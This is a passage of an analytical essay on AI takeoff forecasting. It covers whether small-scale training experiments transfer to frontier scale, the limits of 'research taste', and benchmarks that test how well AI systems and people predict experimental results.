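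Researchers can also carry over the best settings from a small model. A method called μP rescales a network so that the best learning rate stays the same as its layers get wider. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the original experiments transferred settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, and the search used 7% as much compute as the full training run. But μP doesn't guarantee that choices of architecture or training length transfer. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings from a 12-layer image model carried over to wider models but not to a much deeper one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that longer training runs need smaller learning rates, and offers a rule for adjusting them. Such rules let researchers test a new method fairly at large scale without a compute-heavy search, but they don't predict whether the method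 will outperform others.

### Two methods whose loss curves cross

Small tests mislead most when the better method at small scale is the worse one at large scale. Take two methods whose loss above ε depends on compute *C*, measured in multiples of one small test:

$$\text{A: } 2.0\,C^{-0.10} \qquad \text{B: } 2.2\,C^{-0.12}$$

| Compute | Loss above ε, method A | Loss above ε, method B | Compute A needs to match B, relative to B's |
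|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 6.1 |

In the small test, B's loss is 10% higher than A's, so a company that tests only at that size drops B. The two methods have equal loss at about 117 times the compute of the small test. At 1,000 times, switching from A to B lowers loss as much as training A with 1.5 times the compute, and B's advantage keeps growing with scale.

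A second test at ten times the compute would help. B's disadvantage would shrink to 5%, and the researcher could extend the trend to predict a crossing at 117 times the compute of the small test. But if a 1% error in the second test made the gap look like 6% or 4%, she would predict the crossing at about 440 or 50 times instead. If frontier scale were 200 times the small test, the 6% reading would give her the wrong answer.

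Something similar happened with scaling laws. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar efficiency within the range that Kaplan's team tested, but not at larger scales, and for a time developers trained large models on too little data.

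### Which past advances needed large compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sort advances by whether they depend on compute. A compute-independent advance gives similar gains at any scale. A compute-dependent one helps little or hurts at small scale but gives large gains at large scale. They measure each gain by how many times more compute the old method would need to get the same result, using published figures and, for some advances, their own tests, in which they trained two small language models for 50,000 steps each.

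| Advance | Classification | Gain from published figures | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind today's language models | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention, which relates each word to fewer others | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
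| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run the same calculation | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

A researcher testing at the smaller size would have rejected both of the compute-dependent advances that Sanderson and colleagues tested. But the evidence for classifying advances as compute-dependent or compute-independent is thin. The two sizes are close together, and neither compute-dependent advance gave a gain above 1 even at the larger one. Sparse attention also reached a lower final loss than the baseline at the larger size, which is hard to reconcile with its gain of 0.96. The gain from combining the three "independent" advances fell from 3.5 at the smaller size to 1.8 at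 the larger one, so their benefits may also depend on scale, shrinking as it increases.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared whole scaling curves for Transformers with up to about 29 million parameters and LSTMs, the leading design for language before the Transformer, with up to about 20 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A Transformer without four later improvements scaled almost exactly like a modern one, so those improvements seem to help about equally at every size.

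Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 and attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they can reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the switch to Chinchilla scaling. They extrapolate from very small models across an enormous range of compute. In their sensitivity test, the two advances still account for most of the gains if the difference between the Transformer's and LSTM's scaling exponents is 25% larger or smaller.

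They conclude that researchers may struggle to identify the most important ideas early, because such ideas can look modest in small runs. The problem looks milder in their own data on the Transformer, which was already far ahead of the LSTM in small runs. A researcher with little compute would have picked the right design but underestimated its advantage. Such a researcher would miss only ideas that start out behind, like method B above.

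The more worrying implication for takeoff forecasts is that past trends include gains that came from more compute without any new idea, such as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which appears to improve by 63% a year when they compare it with an LSTM and not at all when they compare it with an ordinary Transformer. In a software intelligence explosion, compute stays fixed, so this kind of growth would stop. Forethought lowers its estimate of *r* partly for a similar reason, and these results could justify a larger reduction. How much larger is unclear, because a company with fixed compute could still get the full benefit of any new design at its current scale.

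### When rankings change

Most proposed improvements fail a careful test at moderate scale. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters to compare 19 published modifications with an unmodified baseline. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only two that were clearly better.

They then tried 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. Nine finished training, and each helped or hurt as it had at the smaller size. The other three became unstable and failed, including one of the two clear winners, which failed in all three attempts. The seven modifications that helped ranked quite differently at the two sizes, with a rank correlation of −0.27. Seven items are too few to distinguish this from no correlation, and the gains were under one percentage point, not far above the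 random variation between runs. The small tests therefore separated good ideas from bad ones much better than they ranked the good ones, and a company with thousands of candidates needs to do both.

All the models were trained on the same data, and two modified models came within about 3% of the baseline's loss but scored 6 and 16 percentage points lower on benchmarks. This contradicts an assumption of Lourie and colleagues' method, that models trained on the same data are equally capable if they have the same loss. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking the assumption on a few tasks that take little compute. Zhao and colleagues found the mismatch between loss and benchmark scores mainly in models with changes to how attention produces its output.

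Rankings of training settings can reverse over even smaller differences in size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating a limited dataset 36 times worked better than 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters and worse for one with 80 million. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compares nine configurations of a method that further trains existing models on people's preferences between answers. The best configuration for a model with 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst for one with 4 billion, while the best for 0.6 billion did reasonably well at 8 billion, despite the larger difference in size.

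Results for choosing training data are more encouraging. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the two best data mixtures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model were also the two best at 7 billion, in reverse order, although the third-best fell to fifth. But Lourie and colleagues expect data research to be harder at small scale, because changing the data changes what a given loss means. That would be a serious limit for takeoff models, which count better data as part of software progress.

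A good idea also has to work alongside the others in a company's training recipe. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate improvements and got a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements in one model gave a factor of only 7.9. If thousands of AI researchers each found an improvement in isolation, the total gain would probably be much smaller than the product of their individual gains.

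### What past discoveries cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations that were later used to train the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments in the original paper. About half took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The Transformer's developers trained all the models in their paper on a single machine with eight older chips.

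Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Checking that the result is unchanged doesn't require training a model, though testing some of the nine takes a lot of hardware.

Among the other innovations, the compute used per discovery grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At these rates, compute per discovery rose about 4.6-fold for each tenfold rise in training compute. On this evidence, experiments need more compute as frontier runs grow, but less than proportionally, which is more favorable to an intelligence explosion than Whitfill and Wu's frontier-scale formula.

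Barnett's figures are lower bounds on what developers spent, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. His sample also contains only successes, so it doesn't show how many ideas looked equally good in small experiments and then failed in large models. The results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that many did.

### Agents that improve small training runs

AI agents can already do this kind of research at very small scale. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on training a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they cut training time by 11%. The improvements carried over, but the gain was small, and the larger model was still far from frontier scale.

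*AutoScientists* (2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent on a similar task, where each experiment is a five-minute training run on one chip. The teams found seven improvements in 93 experiments, though one was a recalibration of the starting point, and the single agent found none in 100. The single agent never proposed the teams' first improvement, and quick experiments can only identify a good change if someone thinks to test it.

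Small runs have produced at least one idea that mattered at much larger scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. The third record introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model during training, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. Most of the other records have no similar history of adoption, so we can't estimate from this one success how often ideas from small runs transfer.

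Agents may also fail to notice when a result stops applying. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that moved from an image model with 5.8 million parameters to one with 22 million on a harder dataset. Some training techniques that had hurt the first model helped the second. The agent kept its old choices and rechecked them only after a person prompted it.

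### What the takeoff models assume

AI 2027 lists smaller experiments as one source of speed-up, contributing a factor of 1.2 to 2 for the superhuman coder and a further 1.5 to 3 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that some research loses most of its value when experiments shrink, and they expect companies to invest more in work that needs little compute, such as complicated scaffolds.

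The factor has little direct effect on the forecast. Removing it would lower the coder's speed-up from 5 to about 3.2 and lengthen the first step of the takeoff by about seven weeks. The later factor affects only the estimate of 417 that Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside. Transfer matters far more through the taste multipliers, because an AI that chooses small experiments ten times as well speeds up progress tenfold only if the results hold at large scale.

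The AI Futures Model has no variable for the size of an experiment. Its throughput formula gives compute a fixed weight, so it leaves out the shift towards research that needs less compute, which Lifland allows for by judgement. At the model's median elasticity, lowering compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise maximum throughput from about 87 to about 370 times today's level.

Barnett also expects scarce compute to push researchers towards smaller experiments and different kinds of innovation. But in Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the advances that work at any scale each reduce the compute needed by a factor of less than two, while the Transformer reduces it by a factor of 20 to 50. A forecaster who adds the shift to smaller experiments to the model should therefore consider lowering the gain per experiment as well as raising the number of experiments.

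## The upper limit on choosing experiments well

Smaller tests let a company try more ideas on the same chips, and better judgement lets it learn more from each test. Takeoff forecasts assume that AI's judgement will improve far beyond any human researcher's, so they need an estimate of where the improvement stops.

Kokotajlo and Lifland claim that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times as good as the best humans at selecting experiments, before counting any advantage in implementing them. The dates in AI 2027 depend on a much smaller improvement. Its speed-up rises from 25 for AI that matches the best researcher to 2,000 for superintelligence, a factor of 80. The scenario later shows a speed-up of 1,000,000 by 2035, but they say the story would be much the same if it levelled off at 1,000.

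### The argument for a thousandfold

The argument starts from Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that research taste has a heavy-tailed distribution among human researchers, meaning that people far above the rest are more common than a bell curve would predict. They also see no sign of ability levelling off among the very best. If people were close to a natural limit, we would expect the top researchers to be bunched just below it.

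Kokotajlo and Lifland guess at the upper limit of human research taste by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By this analogy, the best taste a human could have might be as far above today's top researchers as those researchers are above their ordinary peers. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this highly speculative. They are confident only that the limit isn't exactly at the level of the best person alive today.

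Kokotajlo and Lifland infer that if there were 1,000 Earths, or a million, somebody would have about 10 times the taste of today's best researcher. Human minds are also a tiny fraction of possible minds. An AI company could vary the size of the "brain", the learning algorithm and the architecture, and they expect some of these designs to be much better than ours. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can't stand, and then wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

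So they estimate the first factor of 10, but the remaining factor of 100 rests on the variety of possible minds, which is weak evidence about any particular skill. No mind can do better than 50% at predicting fair coin tosses, and the upper limit on choosing experiments well depends on how much of that task is similarly unpredictable.

### Checking the factor of ten

The Lindy estimate depends on who counts as an ordinary peer. The best researcher at a leading company has about 3.25 times the taste of the median researcher there, and 10 to 30 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide if Kokotajlo and Lifland are right about how selective these companies are. A ratio to the average person is meaningless, because the average person can't do AI research at all.

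The comparison with extra Earths is easier to check. Suppose our Earth has 10,000 AI researchers and their taste follows the AI Futures Model's lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53. The best of 10,000 is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the median. The best of 10 million, from 1,000 Earths, is typically about 5.3 above it, which is less than twice as good as our best. The best researcher from a million Earths would be 3 times as good as ours, and finding someone 10 times as good would take around ten million billion Earths.

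The claim holds up much better with a power-law tail. If we fit a Pareto distribution to the same survey answer, with the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median, about 56,000 Earths are enough for a tenfold improvement, which is between the two numbers Kokotajlo and Lifland mention. The two distributions are similar for the researchers we can observe, so we can't use the surveys to choose which one to extrapolate.

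Thomas Kwa doubts a taste multiplier of 50 because nobody has observed a researcher 9 standard deviations above the median. The AI Futures Model caps taste, which makes the extrapolation less extreme, but somebody still has to choose the cap.

### Caps in the models

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AI levels off at the limits of intelligence at the end of the last stage of takeoff. In some simulations the intelligence explosion fades earlier, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more compute.

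A ceiling on taste can matter well before AI reaches it. Better taste alone accelerates progress only while *m*, the number of taste doublings per doubling of effective compute, exceeds 0.315. Suppose *m* starts at 0.5 and falls by the same amount with each doubling of taste, reaching zero at a ceiling of 1,000 times the median researcher's taste. It drops below 0.315 when AI's taste is about 13 times the median researcher's, or 3.5 times the best researcher's. With a ceiling of 100 times the median, it drops below 0.315 at 5.5 times the median. The forecasters say that limits usually have little effect before superintelligence, so *m* presumably falls later in their model than in this example.

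Other models cap software efficiency. Epoch AI's *GATE* allows a 10,000-fold improvement over today by default, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low, while Davidson's 2023 model allows a trillionfold improvement. Forethought's model also caps software efficiency and has no separate limit on taste.

A cap on research taste limits how quickly AI approaches the maximum efficiency that the cap on software allows. A company whose AI never exceeded human taste could still come close to that maximum if it ran enough experiments. In most simulations of METR's model, which has no superhuman taste, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035.

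### What perfect choice is worth

A hypothetical company has 100 ideas and can test only one. The payoffs are lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms, so an idea one standard deviation above the median pays about 2.7 times as much as the median idea. The company forecasts every payoff and tests the idea with the best forecast. The correlation between the forecasts and the true payoffs, both on a logarithmic scale, is ρ, which ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect foresight.

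With *N* ideas and a standard deviation of σ, the expected payoff relative to a random pick is:

$$G = e^{-\rho^2\sigma^2/2}\;\mathrm{E}\!\left[e^{\rho\sigma M}\right]$$

Here *M* is the highest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 ideas and a σ of 1, *G* is 2.0 when ρ is 0.3, 3.9 when ρ is 0.6 and 8.2 when ρ is 1. Perfect foresight (ρ = 1) would be worth only about twice as much as the judgement of the best human researchers if their ρ is 0.6, and about 4 times as much if it is 0.3.

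A larger pool or a wider spread of payoffs makes good choices more valuable. The table gives *G* for a perfect chooser:

| Ideas to choose from | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 32 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 380 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 81 | 2,600 | 35,000 |

At a σ of 1, a perfect chooser's pick is worth 10 random picks once there are about 200 ideas, but it is worth 1,000 only once there are trillions. Reaching 1,000 takes about 100,000 ideas at a σ of 2 and only a few thousand at a σ of 3. *G* can't exceed the number of ideas under any distribution, because the best idea can't be worth more than all of them combined. A thousandfold gain over random choice therefore needs more than 1,000 ideas for every one the company tests.

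The headroom claim is harder to satisfy because it compares AI with the best humans, who already do better than chance. With 10,000 ideas and a σ of 2, a perfect chooser does 7 times as well as one with a ρ of 0.6 and 44 times as well as one with a ρ of 0.3. The ratio gets close to 1,000 only if the AI also considers more ideas. A perfect chooser with a million ideas would do about 670 times as well as a human with a ρ of 0.3 and 100 ideas. AI could plausibly generate a million ideas, but they would need to be as good on average as the human's 100.

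Lifland built a selection model of this kind in early 2024, and *Pseudocode for the model* describes how it works. It starts with a pool of 10,000 experiments, each with its own gain in algorithmic efficiency and its own times for design, coding, running and analysis. A research team with taste *T* looks at *T* experiments at random, ranks them without error, and runs the one with the highest expected gain per week of the team's own work. Taste can't exceed 10,000, because a team at that level has seen the whole pool. The gain grows much more slowly than *T*. If all experiments took equally long and σ were 1, a team with a *T* of 100 would gain about 8 times as much as a team with a *T* of 1.

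In selection models, the value of taste also depends on how many experiments a company can run. For a company with 100 ideas, perfect foresight would raise the average payoff per test 8-fold if it could test only one, nearly 4-fold if it could test 10, and not at all if it could test all 100. The AI Futures Model multiplies taste by experiment throughput as though the two were independent, which is reasonable only while a company has far more ideas than it can test.

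### What nobody can know before the experiment

The largest possible ρ depends on why forecasts go wrong. A researcher may have missed something in existing results that a better researcher would have noticed. Or those results may not contain the answer, so she has to run the experiment to find out. If existing evidence determined only half of the variance in the logarithm of payoffs, no chooser could have a ρ above 0.71, and the best possible choice among the 100 ideas would be worth 4.8 random picks rather than 8.2.

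*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* makes the boldest claim about how much researchers can learn from existing evidence. It argues that researchers with enough taste need no new experiments, because they can infer the next design from experiments already done. In the selection model, this means that ρ can reach 1 with no new data.

A training run is a calculation, so predicting its result exactly would take the same arithmetic as the run and save no compute. Saving compute requires a shortcut, such as a theory that predicts the result from a few small runs. μP, the method for carrying learning rates over to wider models, is a shortcut of this kind for one narrow question.

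It seems that better theory could have removed some past uncertainty. For example, a theorist who knew whether Lourie and colleagues' two normalisation-layer designs had the same minimum loss could have chosen between them without a large training run.

Other results look much harder to foresee. Zhao and colleagues' smaller runs did not show that one of their two clear winners would become unstable at a larger size, though a better theory of training might have predicted it. Researchers cannot predict the random variation between runs, however good their insight, and that variation was not much smaller than the measured gains.

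For small refinements, then, chance probably sets the limit, while for large changes to a training method, the lack of theory probably matters more. Better minds should have the most room to improve on the large changes, but past experiments are least informative about those. Researchers can measure ρ directly by asking people or AI systems to predict existing results, although such tests favour questions that somebody thought worth running.

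### Taste as a stock that goes out of date

The selection model treats ρ as a fixed trait. If researchers instead learn their judgement from experiments, taste is a stock, like capital. Experiments add to it, and it loses value as the field moves to methods and scales where old intuitions fail.

Suppose a researcher's intuitions lose half their value each time effective compute grows tenfold. At METR's starting rate of 13-fold growth a year, that loss takes just under 11 months. If AI progress were 10 times as fast, it would take about a month, and she would need to learn 10 times as many lessons per month to keep the same taste.

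We can put this into the growth law from earlier. Let *K* be the stock of taste, *X* the number of experiments per year, *a* the amount each experiment teaches and *g* the growth rate of software efficiency *S*. If taste wears out in proportion to progress, at a rate δ*g*, it settles where learning balances the loss:

$$K = \frac{aX}{\delta g} \qquad g = \frac{KX}{S^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = X\sqrt{\frac{a}{\delta S^{\beta}}}$$

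With fixed compute, *X* soon stops rising, and *g* then falls as software improves. Progress accelerates only if *a* grows faster than $S^{\beta}$, so the AI has to learn more and more from each experiment. This threshold resembles the one for a taste-only singularity, but it applies to how efficiently AI learns from experiments. Because of the square root, progress accelerates only half as sharply past the threshold.

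This weakens the idea that taste lets a company escape its shortage of compute, since the company needs compute to develop the taste. The size of this effect depends on how fast taste goes out of date. General habits, such as looking for the most informative test, probably last for decades, but a feel for how a particular architecture behaves may not apply to the next one.

AI would also have advantages in building up the stock of taste. Thousands of copies can share everything that any one of them observes, which no human laboratory can do. Training on textbooks, laboratory notes and interviews with experts could give AI much of the taste people already have, but this would be a one-time gain, and that taste would become outdated like any other. Human taste may improve faster too if AI does the coding, because researchers would run more experiments and get more feedback on their guesses.

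### Learning from failures

In the selection model, testing an idea that fails is a waste. In practice, researchers can learn from a failure which related ideas to drop, so a wrong guess can be more useful than a correct guess about something they already understood.

Suppose the 100 ideas come in 10 families of 10, and half of the variance in the logarithm of payoffs is shared within each family. The company starts with no ability to forecast, so ρ is 0. It tests one idea from each family and then picks a second idea from the family that did best. The expected payoff of that pick is about twice that of a random idea, even if none of the first 10 was worth adopting. A forecaster with a ρ of 0.3 would give the company the same gain.

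Research taste also includes interpreting results, so it can keep improving after the ability to pick ideas that work reaches its limit. An AI could be only slightly better than people at guessing which idea will work and still make much faster progress by designing tests that rule out more possibilities.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that only one of 10,000 ideas works. Testing them one at a time takes about 5,000 tests on average. If a single experiment could combine half of the remaining ideas and show whether the working one was among them, 14 tests would always be enough. That is about 360 times fewer, and it requires no ability to predict which idea will work.

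Real training methods can't be tested this efficiently. Gundlach and colleagues found that ideas interfere with one another when researchers combine them. One bad change would often make a large batch of untested changes fail, hiding the good one. An AI that knew which changes could safely share an experiment would get closer to the 14 tests, but it would have to learn that from experiments too.

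## Predicting experimental results as a measure of machine taste

Since 2025, several groups have asked people or AI systems to forecast the results of completed experiments. These studies give estimates of ρ, which in the selection model is the correlation between a chooser's forecasts and the true payoffs of ideas.

Forecasting experimental results is a practical test of research taste. Forecasts can be scored against recorded results, and the forecaster writes no code, so coding skill doesn't affect the score. The same result can be used to test any number of models and people. The task also resembles the decision researchers make every day about whether to run an experiment. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out in *TasteVal* (2026), a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it, and can save the compute for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

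But a forecaster doesn't have to think of the idea, decide whether the question matters, or work out what to do after a surprising result. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested some of these skills together. Six models each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper. The models forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five experiments. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, and three models audited the results.

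The forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but the rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents also proposed many of the same experiments. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of a correctness argument.

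In Kanke's results, when an experiment missed its forecast threshold, reviewers still found the evidence informative about half the time. In one case, four agents tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

### Turning accuracy into a correlation

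Most tests show the forecaster two ideas and ask which one worked better. Suppose true payoffs and forecasts are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. For two ideas drawn at random, the difference between the forecasts and the difference between the payoffs also have correlation ρ. The forecaster picks the better idea when the two differences have the same sign, which happens with probability *P*:

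$$P = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(P-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. Near 50%, each percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.03 to ρ. A test with 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it can't distinguish a ρ of 0.3 from 0 or 0.6.

The formula assumes that the pairs are random draws from the ideas a researcher would choose among. Test designers usually drop nearly tied pairs, because random variation between runs could decide the winner. The remaining pairs are easier, so the formula overestimates ρ.

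We can estimate the size of this error for one test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by about one, two or three standard deviations. A small model trained on past pairs picked the winner 77.1% of the time, and GPT-5, without that training, did so 61.1% of the time. The formula converts these accuracies to ρ values of 0.75 and 0.34. If we instead calculate the accuracy expected at each of the three gaps, and weight each by that gap's share of the test set, we get ρ values of about 0.59 and 0.25.

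### Tests scored by results

The best-known human comparison comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers, where each pair had been compared in the same paper. At least one idea in each pair was published after the training cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and let it search earlier papers, and it picked the winner 77% of the time.

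Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on language processing, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best researcher for each topic once the answers were known raised the human score only to 27.

The human result is weak evidence about how well experts pick ideas. Taken literally, it implies a ρ of about zero, or no ability at all, but the sample is small and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Published ideas have also already survived their inventors' judgement, so the bad ideas that good taste would reject are missing. Researchers at an AI company choose from a pool with far more variation, so their ρ should be higher.

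Published comparisons could also inflate a model's score, because researchers have an incentive to make their own method win, and a model could learn to recognise the new method instead of judging the idea. Wen and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts and found that the system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won. They also tested the system on 33 unpublished pairs, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

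Wen and colleagues' scoring rule makes the comparison with people harder to interpret. They showed the model each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed independently at random for each order would score 25%. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training, which the formula converts to a ρ near zero, although the model may have had some skill that the score didn't reflect.

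*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents? (2026)* avoids the problem of published winners by comparing machine-learning programs. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. A rule that always favoured the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time, so the models weren't simply choosing the more complex one.

Newer models do better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI systems propose and run changes to programs for eight old Kaggle competitions, and asked five models to predict how much each change would move the score. Over 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance (ρ = 0.70) and predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. The worst, Kimi K3, had a ρ of about 0.36.

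Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated the size of large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information does this, because hedging towards the average reduces its errors. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the slope of predictions against outcomes equals the share of variance explained, which is 0.49 for Opus 5.5. The actual slope was 0.61, so its predictions were slightly too extreme, as were those of the other four models.

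The ρ of 0.70 is probably higher than the models would achieve on the ideas a research team chooses between. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, to get a wide range of outcomes. A research team considers only ideas it hopes will help. If the effects of such ideas varied half as much and the forecasting errors stayed the same size, ρ would fall to about 0.44. The competitions are also old and public, so the models may have learned from discussions of them.

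Simple rules can also predict results well. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again (2026)* showed models the first 20% of two training runs and asked which would finish with the lower loss. When the runs differed in learning rate, the models ordered every pair correctly, but so did a baseline that assumed the leading run would stay ahead. On pairs that differed in their code, GPT-5.6 Sol beat this baseline, but another fixed rule solved those pairs too. Claude Opus 5 did better on a harder group of pairs, which differed in how the learning rate fell at the end of training, and ordered about three-quarters of them correctly. A forecasting score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of the best simple rule.

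Forecasts that are accurate for a small experiment may also fail at frontier scale. Suppose a model's forecasts correlate at 0.7 with small-scale results, which correlate at 0.4 with gains at frontier scale. If the forecasts contain no other information about which gains carry over, the model's ρ for frontier gains is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. None of these tests directly measures ρ for frontier gains.

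### What better choices did for an agent

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether better forecasts help an agent that acts on them. The team, mostly at Meta's research lab FAIR, gave an AI agent 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs but ran only one. On their scale, 0 is the worst score of any agent and 1 is the best published result.

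| How the agent chose which candidate to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model read the candidates and the earlier results | 0.711 |
| A language model also saw the results of five-minute pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running every candidate without charge and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The language model's choices captured 42% of the gain available from perfect choice, or 70% with pilot experiments. Both guided agents took about 15 hours to match the random chooser's final score, a speed-up of about 1.6. The evidence for the gain is fairly weak, because a guided run beat a random one only about 59% of the time, with a confidence interval that extended almost down to 50%.

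Foster and colleagues had also tested their method on 1,000 stored pairs from other tasks. Single models picked the better candidate 65–67% of the time, and a combination of three models reached 69%. With pilot experiments, accuracy rose from 79% for five-minute pilots to 84% for four-hour pilots. The formula gives a ρ of 0.44 to 0.57 without pilots and 0.78 to 0.88 with them. Under the normal model, a chooser's best pick captures a share ρ of the possible gain. The 42% and 70% captured in the live test are close to these values, but the two tests used different models and tasks, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

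These values of ρ are probably a little too high. Foster and colleagues dropped near-ties, and they counted a candidate as better if it or any program later developed from it reached the higher score. The agent developed promising candidates further, which gave them more chances to score higher. Accuracy with pilots also measures something other than forecasting, since a pilot is a small experiment that uses compute.

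Choosing the best candidate at every step raised the score by only 0.064. All 15 candidates at each step came from the same model working on the same program, so they were probably about equally promising. Even perfect selection can't find an excellent idea that nobody proposed, and forecasting tests don't measure the ability to propose one.

### Tests scored by opinion

Nobody can quickly check whether a safety proposal or a new research direction was worth pursuing, so some tests compare AI judgements with those of people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, did this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

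The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They estimated human accuracy at 77%, based on how often the scores of researchers outside that researcher's discussion pair favoured the same proposal. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

The rate of agreement between researchers depends heavily on the filtering. Before discussion and without filtering for confidence, they agreed only 53% of the time on proposals that answered the same question. The formula gives a ρ of about 0.09 for 53% and 0.75 for 77%. The 77% figure measures researchers' agreement on clear cases, so a model that scored 77% would not necessarily match them on ordinary ones.

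Fable 5's 60% may be mostly luck. If 19 models each guessed on 92 independent pairs, the best of them would score about 60% on average. But Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real skill. They also report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which leaves only about 4 right out of the other 18, far below chance. On those 18 pairs, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the researchers had been told to ignore.

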